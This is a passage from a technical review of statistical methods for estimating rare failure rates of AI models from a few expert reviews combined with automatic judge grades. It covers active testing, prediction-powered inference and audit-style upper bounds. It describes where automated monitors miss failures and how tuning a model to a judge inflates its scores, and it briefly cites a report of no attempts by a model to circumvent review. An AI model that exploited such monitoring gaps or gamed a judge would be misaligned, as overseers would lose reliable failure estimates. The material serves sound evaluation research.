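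The acquisition rule favoured items where the target gave a low probability to answers that the surrogate gave a high probability. Across the four sentence-classification datasets and all the budgets, this lowered the squared error of the estimated loss by a median of 32%. The surrogate could be much smaller than the target. On financial news with 100 labels, a 7B surrogate cut the error for a 70B target by 38%, and Gemma 3 4B cut it by 49%.

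The method did worse than random sampling in a few cases. When the 70B model served as both surrogate and target on film reviews, the error after 400 labels was 3.4 times as high as with random sampling. Mislabeled data caused this, as 75% of the 45 sentences on which the target had the highest loss had the wrong label. Removing the high-loss sentences solved the problem. On MMLU, for the 70B target with examples in its prompt, the error after 400 labels was 30% higher than with random sampling when the surrogate was the 7B model and 40% higher when it was the 70B model, though Berrada and colleagues describe the failures on MMLU as graceful.

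A real review yields only one of many possible samples, so it doesn't show how much the estimate would vary between them. Berrada and colleagues propose estimating this variation with a bootstrap. They redraw the same number of weighted losses from the single run, at random with replacement, and average them. The variance of 1,000 such averages estimates the mean squared error. The method has no theoretical guarantee, because each draw in the original run depends on earlier ones, but it worked fairly well in their tests. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time overall, and about 94% of the time in most runs with at least 100 labels.

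The bootstrap would be much less reliable for rare failures because it can only reuse losses in the sample. When the experts find no unflagged failures, the bootstrap would understate the error of the even split about as badly as the standard formula does.

### Why LURE failed on longer answers

Berrada and colleagues tested models that gave one-word or one-letter answers. Liu and colleagues first tried to extend Berrada's approach to models that write out their reasoning before answering. They kept LURE and drew questions according to the surrogate's uncertainty, which they measured by the average entropy of its word choices in one version and by semantic entropy in another. With 100 labels, neither version beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks.

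Entropy over word choices is a poor signal because it rises whenever the same answer can be phrased in several ways. Semantic entropy avoids this problem but didn't help, so Liu and colleagues blame the weights given to the selected questions. A question that the surrogate is confident about but the target gets wrong has a small chance of selection, and therefore a very large weight if selected. They found that these mismatches were systematic and that a few could dominate the estimate.

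Even a little disagreement between the surrogate and the target can make active testing worse than random sampling. Suppose the surrogate rates half of the questions as safe, and each of these is a tenth as likely to be reviewed as it would be under random sampling. If the target gets 5% of the safe half wrong and 30% of the other half, the estimate's variance is about twice that of random sampling. If it gets only 0.5% of the safe half wrong, the variance is 38% lower than random sampling's. Whether active testing helps therefore depends mostly on how often the target fails where the surrogate predicts success.

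The trouble seems to come from widely varying weights, since the stratified method that Liu and colleagues adopted instead also uses weights but keeps them fairly similar. Semantic entropy is especially awkward to use with LURE because many questions have an entropy of exactly zero. Sampling in proportion to entropy would never select these questions, so an unbiased version needs a minimum selection probability, and every failure among them then gets the largest weight allowed.

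Other differences could explain why one team succeeded and the other didn't. Berrada and colleagues usually compared the surrogate's predictions with the target's, while Liu and colleagues used only the surrogate's uncertainty about the question. This can't be the whole explanation, because Berrada and colleagues also tried the surrogate's uncertainty alone on one target, and it still worked well. They also estimated a logarithmic loss, which varies smoothly with the probability the target gave to the correct label. Liu and colleagues instead checked each final answer against an answer key, so a confident mistake counted the same as a narrow one.

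The teams also measured success differently. Berrada and colleagues reported the median squared error over repeated runs, as Kossen and colleagues had done, while Liu and colleagues reported the mean over 3,000 runs. Rare, very large errors can raise the mean a lot while barely changing the median. The earlier plan with 490 flagged reviews and 10 unflagged ones had three times the root mean squared error of random review, but it would look five times as accurate by median error, which is about 0.02 points compared with 0.1 for random review. Berrada and colleagues limited such errors by keeping every output's chance of review above about a tenth of its chance under random review, so the choice of measure probably explains only part of the difference between the teams' results. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

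Expert review resembles both experiments in some ways. A judge reads the target's actual output, which should predict failure better than a surrogate's uncertainty about the question. But the verdicts are pass or fail, and an evaluator who gets only one sample should care about occasional very large errors.

In *Generative Active Testing*, Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026) also kept LURE but changed the task. For each multiple-choice question in medicine or science, they turned the target's second-ranked answer into a statement and had the target judge it true or false. This made its uncertainty comparable across questions with different options. Their best rule for choosing questions reduced the squared error by about 40% relative to random sampling, averaged over three datasets and budgets of 5% to 50% of the pool. Choosing by raw entropy nearly doubled the error.

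It isn't clear why the best rule worked. Its score is −½(log p + log(1 − p)), where p is the target's probability that the statement is true. Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe the rule as giving less weight to cases where the model is deceptively confident. But the score is 0.69 when p is 50% and 2.3 when p is 99%, so drawing in proportion to it would favour confident answers. If the experiments did that, the gain may have come from checking confident answers more often, which would fit the poor results from raw entropy.

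### Finding failures and estimating accuracy in code models

The largest comparison of selection methods, *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026), checked whether results from image classifiers carry over to models that classify code. It tested 13 selection strategies on 17 models and three tasks: finding vulnerabilities, recognising clones (two pieces of code that do the same thing), and spotting signs of technical debt (shortcuts that make code harder to maintain). A failure here is a wrong classification.

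Twelve of the strategies used one of seven signals to choose items. Some signals, such as the model's confidence or the margin between its top two answers, measured uncertainty. Others measured how unusual an item's internal representation was compared with the training data. The table gives typical results for 200 labels, using the best combination of strategy and signal for each purpose.

| Task | Failures found at random | Most failures found | Error of the accuracy estimate at random | Lowest error |
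|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | 41 | 97 | 2.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Technical debt | 80 | 126 | 3.4 points | 2.1 points |
| Vulnerabilities | 77 | 95 | 3.4 points | 2.8 points |

The best combinations are somewhat flattering, because an evaluator would have to pick one of 84 before seeing the results.

Different methods were best for finding failures and for estimating accuracy. DeepEST found the most failures in vulnerability detection, but its accuracy estimates were off by 8 to 10 points, at least twice the error of random sampling. Two other strategies generally gave the most accurate estimates. Both divide the items into groups covering the whole range of a signal, then sample at random within each group. They found about as many failures as random sampling.

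Across all tasks and budgets, confidence and margin were the best signals for finding failures early, while two of the representation-based signals gave the most reliable accuracy estimates. But the choice of strategy mattered more than the choice of signal. In vulnerability detection, one of the two grouping strategies had an error of 2.8 to 3.3 points whichever signal it used, and did best with entropy, an uncertainty signal. A strategy that favoured risky items had errors of 16 to 33 points.

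### How rare were the failures?

We can learn little from most of these experiments about failures that happen once in a thousand outputs. The lowest failure rate was about 20% in the experiments by Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 3.9% in those by Berrada and colleagues and 2% in those by Kossen and colleagues. Asgari and colleagues tested one clone detector with a failure rate of 1%. With 200 labels, their best strategy estimated its accuracy with an error of about 0.5 percentage points. That is a useful improvement on the 0.7 points given by the formula for random sampling, but it is still half the failure rate.

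Marchant and Rubinstein tested conditions much closer to rare failures. Most of their tests involved classifiers that decide whether two database records describe the same thing, such as one product listed by two shops. Matches are very scarce, and one pool had 3,381 non-matching pairs for every match.

Marchant and Rubinstein's method, adaptive importance sampling, begins with the classifier's own scores. It sorts the pool into 256 bins by score and arranges the bins in a tree, so that bins with similar scores share a branch. After each batch of labels, it updates its estimate of how common matches are in each bin. If a low-scoring bin yields an unexpected match, the estimate rises for that bin and, to a lesser extent, for its neighbours, and the next batch draws more from all of them. Each label keeps the weight from the batch in which it was drawn. A floor on the sampling rate prevents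 any bin from dropping out, and this floor falls as experts label more of the pool. Marchant and Rubinstein recommend small batches so that the sampling plan updates often, but this limits how many experts can work at once.

They mainly estimated the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted matches that are real with the share of real matches that the classifier finds. Since

F1 = 2 × (matches found)/(2 × (matches found) + errors)

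and a classifier can't find more matches than exist, the published figures give an upper limit on the number of errors in each pool.

| Pool | Record pairs | Real matches | Errors, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Google products | 676,267 | 200 | 1,018 (0.15%) |
| Abt and Buy products | 53,753 | 50 | 68 (0.13%) |
| Restaurants | 149,747 | 45 | 10 (0.007%) |
| DBLP and ACM publications | 53,946 | 20 | 2 (0.004%) |

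These failure rates are similar to the running example's or far lower. On the Abt and Buy products, random sampling and proportional stratified sampling had at least ten times the mean squared error of the methods that favoured likely matches. After 2,000 labels, the adaptive method had the lowest estimation error, or tied for it, on every pool except the publications pool, one of the seven, where the classifier had made only about two errors. Marchant and Rubinstein report similar trends for accuracy, which is one minus the failure rate.

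So sampling likely failures more often can work when failures are this rare, given 2,000 labels and a score that helps identify them. It is less certain that updating the sampling plan helps. When the classifier's scores were accurate from the start, a fixed importance sample did about as well as the adaptive one.

With 500 reviews, updating the surrogate would help even less in the running example. Even under Neyman allocation, the experts usually find none of the failures that the judge missed, so the surrogate has no examples of them to learn from. It would have six or seven failures from the flagged outputs and might learn to recognise false alarms. But even if it predicted every flagged verdict perfectly and the experts used all 500 reviews on unflagged outputs, the standard error would fall only from 0.075 to 0.063 points. Adding the third stratum of borderline outputs described earlier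 lowers it to 0.059 points without updating. With so few reviews, evaluators would gain more from improving the judge's scores on unflagged outputs before the review than from updating a surrogate during it.

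## How far can automatic grades stretch the expert labels?

So far, the judge has only influenced which outputs the experts review, and the estimates have used expert labels alone. But the judge has graded the 99,500 outputs that no expert reads. Evaluators can include those grades in the estimate if they use the expert labels to correct the judge's mistakes. When failures are common, this can usefully reduce the number of expert labels needed. In the running example it saves almost none, because the judge makes more mistakes than the model does.

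### The difference estimator

Let gᵢ be the judge's grade for output i. It could be 1 for a flagged output and 0 for an unflagged one, or a predicted probability of failure. The difference estimator takes the average grade over the whole pool and adds the average gap between expert label and grade on the reviewed outputs:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × (sum of gᵢ over the pool) + (1/n) × (sum of yᵢ − gᵢ over the reviewed outputs)

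For example, suppose a judge flags 20% of a pool. In a random sample from that pool, experts label 15% of the outputs as failures, and the judge flags 22% of the outputs. The average gap between the expert and judge labels is 15 − 22 = −7 percentage points, so the estimated failure rate for the pool is 20 − 7 = 13%. This is lower than the experts' 15% because, by chance, the judge flagged a larger share of the sample than of the pool.

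The estimator is unbiased even if the judge is terrible. In a random sample, the average gap is correct on average, so it averages (1/N) × Σ(yᵢ − gᵢ) over repeated samples. Adding the first term gives

(1/N) × Σgᵢ + (1/N) × Σ(yᵢ − gᵢ) = (1/N) × Σyᵢ

which is the true failure rate. The grades cancel, so the result holds for a judge that grades at random or gets every output wrong. A bad judge affects only the variance.

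Survey statisticians have long used this estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extends the same idea into a general method for combining a few labels with many machine predictions. The method gives valid confidence intervals for averages, quantiles and regression coefficients without assuming anything about the quality of the predictions. Fogliato and colleagues point out that, for a simple average such as a failure rate, the method is the same as the difference estimator.

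The proof requires the grades to be independent of the expert labels used for the correction. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that if the same data both train the predictor and correct it, the prediction errors look too small and the confidence intervals become too narrow. The same would happen if evaluators rewrote the judge's instructions until the judge agreed with the experts on the reviewed outputs. The gap between its grades and the expert labels would shrink on those outputs but not on the rest of the pool.

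Each new model also needs its own expert labels, because evaluators can't safely reuse a gap measured on an earlier model. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) note in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* that a judge's bias can become substantially worse when developers tune a model to score well with that judge.

### Correcting 500 random reviews

In the running example, the judge flags 1% of the pool and the true failure rate is 0.1%, so the correction has to remove 0.9 percentage points. The experts have to measure that gap from 500 random reviews.

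A typical sample contains about five false alarms and no failures. The average gap is −5/500, or −1 percentage point, and the estimated failure rate is zero. Each additional false alarm in the sample lowers the estimate by 0.2 points, twice the true failure rate. The estimate is negative in about 30% of samples.

The variance shows how much harm this does. The gap yᵢ − gᵢ is 1 for each of the 20 missed failures, −1 for each of the 920 false alarms, and 0 for everything else. Its variance is

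940/100,000 − 0.009² ≈ 0.0093

The variance of the labels is about 0.0010, so using the judge this way makes the variance about 9.3 times higher than using the expert labels alone. The standard error rises from 0.141 to 0.432 points, the same as if the experts had reviewed only 54 outputs and the judge had not been used.

When failures and judge errors are both rare, the raw correction helps only if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. Here the judge makes 940 mistakes and the model makes 100, so the raw correction does not help.

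*PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by multiplying every grade by a coefficient, k:

estimated failure rate = k × (average grade in the pool) + average of (yᵢ − k × gᵢ) over the reviewed outputs

Setting k = 0 ignores the judge, and k = 1 gives the raw correction. The estimate is unbiased for any k fixed in advance. The variance is lowest when k equals the covariance between labels and grades divided by the variance of the grades, which here is

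k = 0.00079/0.0099 ≈ 0.08

This is the difference between the failure rates of the flagged and unflagged groups, 8% and 0.02%. In effect, the tuned estimator counts a flag as an 8% chance of failure instead of a certain failure. The variance falls by the squared correlation between labels and grades, about 6%, and the standard error is 0.137 points. The 500 reviews then give the same precision as about 534 reviews without the grades.

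Even this small gain requires knowing the coefficient k. Liu, Zou and colleagues note that fitting it to a few labels can add substantial variability. In the running example, 500 random reviews include no flagged failures about two-thirds of the time. When that happens, the fitted coefficient is about zero, so the evaluators are using the labels alone.

### Why the judge is more useful for choosing reviews

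Using the same judge to divide the reviews between flagged and unflagged outputs reduces the variance by a factor of 3.5. The table compares these uses of the judge and adds a second judge that catches the same 80 failures with no false alarms.

| Use of the judge, with 500 reviews | Standard error, 920 false alarms | Standard error, no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.141 points | 0.141 points |
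| Raw correction of random reviews | 0.432 points | 0.063 points |
| Tuned correction of random reviews | 0.137 points | 0.063 points |
| Choosing the reviews (Neyman allocation) | 0.075 points | 0.063 points |

False alarms from the automatic judge ruin its usefulness for correcting results from randomly chosen expert reviews, but only modestly harm its usefulness for choosing which outputs experts review. If the judge raises no false alarms, correcting the results of random reviews works as well as using the judge to choose the reviews.

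This is because the variance of the labels has two parts. One comes from the difference in failure rates between the groups, and the other from the mix of failures and acceptable outputs within each group. Correction removes only the first part, by adjusting for how many flagged outputs happened to fall in the sample. In the running example, that part is 6% of the total, because even among flagged outputs most labels are "acceptable". Reducing the other 94% requires moving reviews to where they are most informative. Tuned correction and proportional allocation have the same standard error because both only fix the balance between the groups.

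More detailed scores don't necessarily help the correction. Suppose the judge also identified the 9,900 borderline outputs described earlier, which contain 15 of the 20 missed failures. Using this information to choose which outputs to review would increase the gain from 3.5-fold to 5.7-fold, but the gain from tuned correction would still be about 6%. Only 0.15% of the borderline outputs fail, so treating them as slightly riskier barely changes the average grade.

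Once the evaluators have divided the reviews by group, correcting with the same flags adds nothing, because every output in a group has the same grade and the sample average always equals the group average. A numerical score can still vary within a group, but in practice this variation adds little information. Liu, Zou and colleagues tested this on three sets of human preferences between chatbot answers and on 19 question-answering systems, with labels for a quarter of each pool. After they sorted the items into ten strata by score, even the best correction lowered the mean squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%. Correction helped more with fewer, broader strata. Fogliato and colleagues had also found that the difference and Horvitz-Thompson estimators performed similarly on stratified samples.

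Correction within strata is more promising when the strata come from something other than the judge's score. Fisch and colleagues give the example of a judge that can reliably check an answer about the capital of France but not one about the best way to cook a hamburger. Their method fits a separate coefficient in each stratum, so it relies on the judge heavily for the first kind of question and lightly for the second. They prove that when estimating an average from a large sample, this method's variance is no higher than that of using one coefficient for all strata.

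### Choosing and correcting together

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combined the two uses of the judge. Each output enters the sample independently with its own inclusion probability πᵢ, and the estimator divides each gap by that probability:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ [gᵢ + δᵢ(yᵢ − gᵢ)/πᵢ]

where δᵢ is 1 if the experts review output i and 0 if they don't. If every grade is zero, this is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. If every πᵢ is the same, it is prediction-powered inference. The evaluators fix only the average number of reviews. With a budget of 500, the actual number would typically vary by about 20.

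Since δᵢ has variance πᵢ(1 − πᵢ), the variance of the estimate for a fixed pool is

(1/N²) × Σ (yᵢ − gᵢ)² × (1/πᵢ − 1)

A large gap between the expert label yᵢ and the automatic grade gᵢ adds the most error to the estimate when the output had little chance of review. The best review probability πᵢ is proportional to the square root of the expected value of (yᵢ − gᵢ)², given everything known about the output before review. The derivation is the same as for the square-root rule.

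That expected value has two parts. Let mᵢ be the output's true probability of failure given what is known, and let σᵢ² = mᵢ(1 − mᵢ) be the variance of its label. Then

expected (yᵢ − gᵢ)² = σᵢ² + (mᵢ − gᵢ)²

If the judge's grade is a perfectly calibrated probability, gᵢ = mᵢ and the second part disappears. Then only the average of σᵢ²/πᵢ depends on the sampling plan, and the best inclusion probability is proportional to σᵢ, the standard deviation of the label. This is Neyman's rule applied to individual outputs. If the grades are poorly calibrated, the evaluators also have to use reviews to correct them.

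In the running example, using raw flags as grades makes the estimate worse than leaving the grades out. With raw flags, the best plan reviews about 203 flagged outputs and 297 unflagged ones, and the standard error is 0.101 points. With every grade set to zero and the reviews chosen by the square-root rule, the standard error is 0.075 points. Calibrated grades of 8% and 0.02% lower it only to 0.074 points, so nearly all of the benefit comes from choosing which outputs to review.

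The standard measure of uncertainty can also work poorly when failures are rare. For pass-or-fail labels, Zrnic and Candès use twice the smaller of the predicted probabilities of failure and success. This measure is highest for outputs that could go either way, which makes sense when both outcomes are common. When failures are rare, it is proportional to the predicted probability of failure, and sampling in proportion to it does no better than random review in the running example.

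Zrnic and Candès recommend blending in some uniform sampling, as in a defensive mixture. An equal blend would reduce the standard error from 0.141 to 0.083 points. In their 2024 experiments on opinion polls, census records and proteins, the full method needed, in the best case, over 80% fewer labels than a method that used no predictions.

Later work applies the rule to language model judges. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates each label's standard deviation from the labels collected so far and sets the inclusion probabilities in proportion to it, with a floor. On human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers, the method needed about 870 labels to reach an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.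 The intervals also remain valid whenever evaluators stop. But the failure rate in the running example is 0.1%, a hundredth of that interval's width. The method also begins to learn the standard deviations after as few as 30 labels, and 30 random reviews would have only about a 3% chance of including a failure.

### When the uncertainty scores are wrong

Li and colleagues, who adjust the blend to the quality of the uncertainty scores, recommend a geometric path from the active plan to a uniform one. The inclusion probabilities are then proportional to

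(active probability)^(1 − t) × (uniform probability)^t

where t runs from 0 for the active plan to 1 for the uniform one. This path suits rare failures well. If the active plan samples in proportion to the probability of failure, the halfway point samples in proportion to its square root, which is almost exactly the best plan. In the running example, moving halfway reduces the standard error from 0.141 to 0.075 points.

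Li and colleagues choose t by fitting a model of the predictor's squared errors, using past data or a first batch of labels, and taking the value with the lowest predicted variance. Because this error model may be wrong, they also consider a range of possible mistakes in it and pick the t with the lowest worst-case variance. The less reliable the error model, the wider the range and the closer the plan moves to uniform sampling.

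The method was tested on a survey about a presidential candidate's messaging. When few labels were available to fit the error model, ordinary active sampling had a much higher variance than uniform sampling, while the robust version was never worse than either. The robust version did about as well on three tasks that used GPT-4o's stated confidence to choose which texts people should label, including one on misinformation in headlines. Ordinary active sampling often gave wide intervals on these tasks because GPT-4o was overconfident.

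The guarantee holds only as the sample grows, and Li and colleagues say the results are sensitive to the range of mistakes considered. Rare failures make both problems worse because an early sample may contain none, which is also why small pilots mislead Neyman allocation. In the running example, a first batch of 100 random reviews would contain no failures about 90% of the time.

The method also needs comparing with simpler alternatives. Liu, Zou and colleagues adapted it to their 19 question-answering systems. It beat uniform sampling with the same pilot labels on 18 of them, but beat proportional sampling within score strata on only four. Most of its apparent advantage came from comparing it with a method that made less use of the scores.

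### Putting limits on the judge's error rates

All of these methods treat the grades as numbers that may or may not track the labels. Another approach is to model the judge's mistakes. If the judge flags a share T of real failures and a share A of acceptable outputs, the share of the pool that it flags is

flagged share = T × p + A × (1 − p)

Solving for the failure rate gives

p = (flagged share − A)/(T − A)

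In the running example, T is 80% and A is 0.921%, so p = (1% − 0.921%)/(80% − 0.921%) = 0.1%. Evaluators who knew T and A exactly would need no expert labels, but in practice they have to estimate both.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* estimates p, T and A together by finding the values that make the observed labels and grades most probable. It also restricts T and A to plausible ranges, by default 75% intervals calculated from the expert labels. The restriction lowers the variance by ruling out extreme values, but it introduces bias if the true rates lie outside the ranges. More data does not remove this bias, so the restricted method has an advantage in small samples, but an unrestricted one eventually becomes more accurate as the sample grows.

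The paper tested the method on a toxic-comment classifier and on Alpaca-7B, an early chat model that sometimes gives unsafe answers. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of alternatives such as PPI++. A version with separate error rates for each stratum was up to about 30% better than the strongest competitor, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

When failures are rare, the estimated failure rate is much more sensitive to errors in the false alarm rate A than to errors in T. According to the paper, a small error in A biases the estimate (1 − p)/p times as much as an equal error in T, which is 999 times in the running example. Under the formula above, if the evaluators assume that T is 70% instead of 80%, they estimate a failure rate of 0.11%, close to the true rate of 0.1%. If they assume that A is 0.82% instead of 0.92%, they estimate 0.23%, more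 than twice the true rate.

With 500 random reviews, the standard error of the judge's estimated false alarm rate is about 0.43 percentage points, four times the failure rate. Keeping this source of error below 20% of the failure rate would take more than 350,000 labelled outputs. A range for the false alarm rate based on 500 labels is therefore too wide to help much. A narrower range taken from an earlier model could be seriously wrong if the judge flags slightly more of the new model's acceptable outputs.

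Other methods allow bias for a different purpose. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely a judge's scores track human ones. It draws 20 random subsets and sends people the one in which the judge's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement across the whole pool. This reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with a random subset. Evaluators can use the result to decide how far to trust a judge, but it doesn't measure how often the model under test fails.

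### A theoretical limit on correction

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that correction can at most double the value of the expert labels when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. Score each output 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it is a failure, and let the judge's grade also be 1 or 0. Let b be the share of outputs that are acceptable, and a the share on which the judge and the expert agree. The theorem has these conditions:

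- The experts label a random sample, and the judge grades both that sample and any number of further outputs drawn independently from the same source.
- The estimator is unbiased and uses only the labels and grades, not the content of the outputs.
- The judge is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, on acceptable outputs and on failures alike.
- The agreement rate satisfies 0.5 ≤ a ≤ b.

Under these conditions, no estimator can have less than half the variance of the plain average of the expert labels, no matter how many outputs the judge grades.

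The proof has two steps. The first shows that the variance can fall by at most a factor of

1/(1 − squared correlation between labels and grades)

and that a tuned coefficient achieves this in the limit of unlimited grades. The second shows that when 0.5 ≤ a ≤ b, the squared correlation can't exceed one half, which makes the factor at most 2. For judges that give probabilities instead of verdicts, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit, but only for prediction-powered inference and with a different measure of agreement.

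The running example meets the last condition. The model's outputs are acceptable 99.9% of the time, and the judge agrees with the experts on 99.06% of them. The limit is therefore 2, and the actual gain from tuned correction is 1.07. The limit would still hold if failures were scored as 1 instead, because the correlation doesn't depend on which outcome is scored as 1. The condition would only appear to fail, because b would be 0.1%.

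Dorner and colleagues also show that a high agreement rate does not guarantee any gain. In the running example, a judge that never flagged anything would agree with the experts more often than the actual judge does.

The theorem does not apply when the experts' sample is deliberately uneven, because it assumes that the labelled outputs are a random sample. With the same judge and the same 500 reviews, Neyman allocation reduces the variance by a factor of 3.5, well above the theorem's limit. Dorner and colleagues say that their results concern uniform sampling, but that the first step of the proof still applies within each stratum, where the reviews are random. So once the evaluators have divided the reviews among the strata, the grades can improve the estimate only as far as they correlate with the labels inside a stratum.

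For random samples, the evidence agrees with the theorem. Dorner and colleagues tested it in 2024 on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers. The best possible gain exceeded 2 only when the leading models of the time judged much weaker ones. They also report that in earlier studies of prediction-powered inference for evaluating language models, the gain was rarely above 1.5 and always below 2.

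A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model has a higher limit, 2/ε, where ε is the judge's number of mistakes divided by the model's. The judge without false alarms makes 20 mistakes and the model makes 100, so ε is 0.2 and the limit is 10. The judge's actual gain is 5. Dorner and colleagues expect such gains where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or where developers have enough data to train a specialised judge.

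But judges need to be more accurate as models improve. To grade a model that fails once in 1,000 outputs, a judge has to be wrong less than once in 1,000. By the rule of three, confirming that before relying on the judge would take about 3,000 expert reviews of randomly chosen outputs, with no mistakes by the judge. That is six times the budget in the running example.

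## What can be claimed when the review finds few failures or none?

Neyman's rule divides 500 reviews into 81 of flagged outputs and 419 of unflagged ones. With this division, the estimated failure rate is unbiased and its standard error is about half that of reviewing outputs at random, but the estimate from any single set of 500 reviews is usually too low. To claim that a model is safe enough, evaluators also need an upper limit on its failure rate, and choosing well which outputs to review improves this limit much less than it improves the estimate.

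### Most of the estimates are too low

In about 92% of samples, the experts find no unflagged failures, and the estimated failure rate is around 0.08%. In most of the other 8%, they find one, and the estimate rises to about 0.32%. Overall, the estimate is below the true rate about 74% of the time.

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. It assumes that estimates from repeated samples would follow a normal curve, and that one sample is enough to estimate their spread. Neither assumption holds here, because the estimates form separate clusters, and when the experts find no unflagged failures, the calculated standard error is about 0.03 percentage points instead of 0.075. As a result, the interval contains the true rate in only about 80% of samples. If the judge had missed 200 failures instead of 20, the interval would contain the true rate in about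 57% of samples, because it would miss almost every time the experts found no unflagged failures.

Financial auditors faced this problem in the 1950s. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a 1988 report from the US National Research Council, describes 55 sets of customer accounts with a median error rate of 2.4%. A sample of 100 items from a typical set would contain about two errors, and a sample with none would give an estimated standard deviation of zero.

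*Sequential Stratified Inference for the Mean* (Spertus, Sridhar and Stark, 2024) gives a more extreme example. Two equal strata each contain 1% zeros and 99% values slightly above 0.505, so the true mean is 0.5. With 50 draws from each stratum, there is a 37% chance of drawing no zeros. Every value in the sample is then identical, and a standard t-test appears to show with certainty that the mean is above 0.5.

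*Sample Design for Audit Populations* (2018) warns that confidence intervals for one common estimator can contain the true value less often than their stated confidence level, even when the data pass the usual large-sample checks.

### How many failures could the judge have missed?

The reasoning behind the rule of three gives an upper limit without relying on the normal curve. After 419 clean unflagged reviews, the 95% limit on the unflagged failure rate satisfies

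(1 − p)⁴¹⁹ = 0.05

which gives p = 0.71%, or about 700 of the 99,000 unflagged outputs. That is 35 times the number the judge actually missed, and it doesn't yet include any flagged failures. By comparison, 500 clean random reviews would give a limit of 0.6% for the whole pool.

The comparison slightly favours random review, because random review finds at least one failure 39% of the time, and one failure in 500 reviews raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 0.95%. The average limit over repeated samples is about 0.8% for both designs. Neyman allocation cuts the variance of the estimate by a factor of 3.5 but barely lowers the limit.

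The estimate is more precise because the judge misses few failures, but the evaluators don't know how many it misses. A guarantee has to hold for every pool that could plausibly have produced the same verdicts, including pools where the judge missed hundreds of failures. The evaluators can rule those pools out only by having more unflagged outputs reviewed or by making an assumption about the judge.

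Lowering the limit for the unflagged group to 0.1% takes about 3,000 reviews that find no failures. If the true rate is 0.02%, the chance that all 3,000 outputs are clean is only about 55%. Even if they are, and the experts also read all the flagged outputs and find the 80 failures among them, the limit for the whole pool is about 0.18%.

Assuming a minimum share of failures that the judge flags requires far fewer expert reviews. Suppose the experts find 6 failures among the 81 flagged outputs they review, which gives an upper limit of about 141 failures in the flagged group. If the judge flags at least half of all failures, the pool contains at most 282, or 0.28%. If it flags at least 80%, the limit is 0.18%, the same as from the 4,000 reviews.

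Evaluators could support the weaker assumption by testing the judge on failures found without its help. If the judge caught five out of five, they could conclude with 95% confidence that it catches at least half of failures like those. But when the failure rate is 0.1%, finding five failures by random sampling takes about 5,000 reviews. Failures that are planted or taken from an earlier model are easier to obtain but may also be easier for the judge to catch.

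To turn a published zero into an upper limit, a reader needs to know how many samples there were and how the evaluators chose them. Reichherzer and colleagues point out, for example, that the system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a 0.0% share of samples and no attempts by the model to circumvent an automatic review.

### Bounds from financial auditing

Auditors have long needed upper limits on total error that work when a sample contains few errors or none. They often sample individual units of money, which makes an item's chance of selection proportional to its recorded value. Hendriks and colleagues (2004) give the example of an auditor who draws 100 euros from an account of €1 million, so that each sampled euro stands for €10,000. If the auditor finds one error, the usual upper limit on the total error is 4.75 times that amount, or €47,500, which is more than the €40,000 the auditor would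 accept. With no errors, the limit would be about €30,000, which the auditor would accept.

An item can also be partly wrong. Kenneth Stringer, of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, developed a limit for this case with the Princeton statistician Frederick Stephan and presented it in 1963. It uses each item's taint, the share of its recorded value that is wrong. Let u(j) be the exact upper limit on the error rate when a sample of n contains j errors, and sort the taints from largest to smallest. The Stringer bound is

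u(0) + (u(1) − u(0)) × largest taint + (u(2) − u(1)) × second-largest taint + …

With 100 draws and no errors, the bound is about 3%. One completely wrong item raises it by about 1.7 percentage points, and a half-wrong item raises it by half as much. Evaluators could use the same formula for failures graded by severity.

The bound can also be used for uneven samples by setting each failure's taint to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, then multiplying the result by that largest weight. But nobody has proved that the bound always reaches its stated confidence. According to *Modified Stringer bounds* (2000), simulations suggest that it is conservative, meaning higher than it needs to be. The paper also cites a proof by Bickel, but the confidence level this proof guarantees is practically zero for a sample of several hundred.

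### Bounds from election auditing

Risk-limiting audits give elections a firmer guarantee. Officials check paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won, or until they have counted every ballot by hand. If the reported outcome is wrong, the audit has a known minimum chance of leading to a full count. Experts reviewing AI outputs have no such fallback, because they can't read every output.

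Some audits have to combine evidence from different strata. In Colorado, counties with 98.2% of voters had machines that let auditors compare individual ballots with the machine's record, while the other counties did not. *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (Ottoboni, Stark and colleagues, 2018) considers every way that an error large enough to change the outcome could be divided between the two groups of counties. The audit can stop only when the evidence rules out every division.

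The same idea gives a limit for the running example. Suppose the pool contained F failures in total, with F₁ flagged and F₂ unflagged. For each possible division, we calculate a P-value, which here is the chance of getting an estimate as low as the one observed. The experts found 6 flagged failures and no unflagged ones, so

P-value = (chance of at most 6 failures in 81 flagged reviews) × (chance of none in 419 unflagged reviews)

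We can rule out a total of F failures if every way of dividing them between flagged and unflagged outputs has a P-value below 5%. The hardest division to rule out has about 38 flagged failures and 697 unflagged ones, which puts the limit at 735 failures, or 0.74% of outputs. Spertus and colleagues credit this approach to Wendell and Schmee, who improved on a simpler method by Wright. Wright's method calculates a limit for each stratum at a stricter confidence level, about 97.5% for two strata, and adds the limits together.

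The table applies these and other methods to the same verdicts.

| Method | 95% upper limit | Guaranteed for any pool? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal curve | 0.12% | No |
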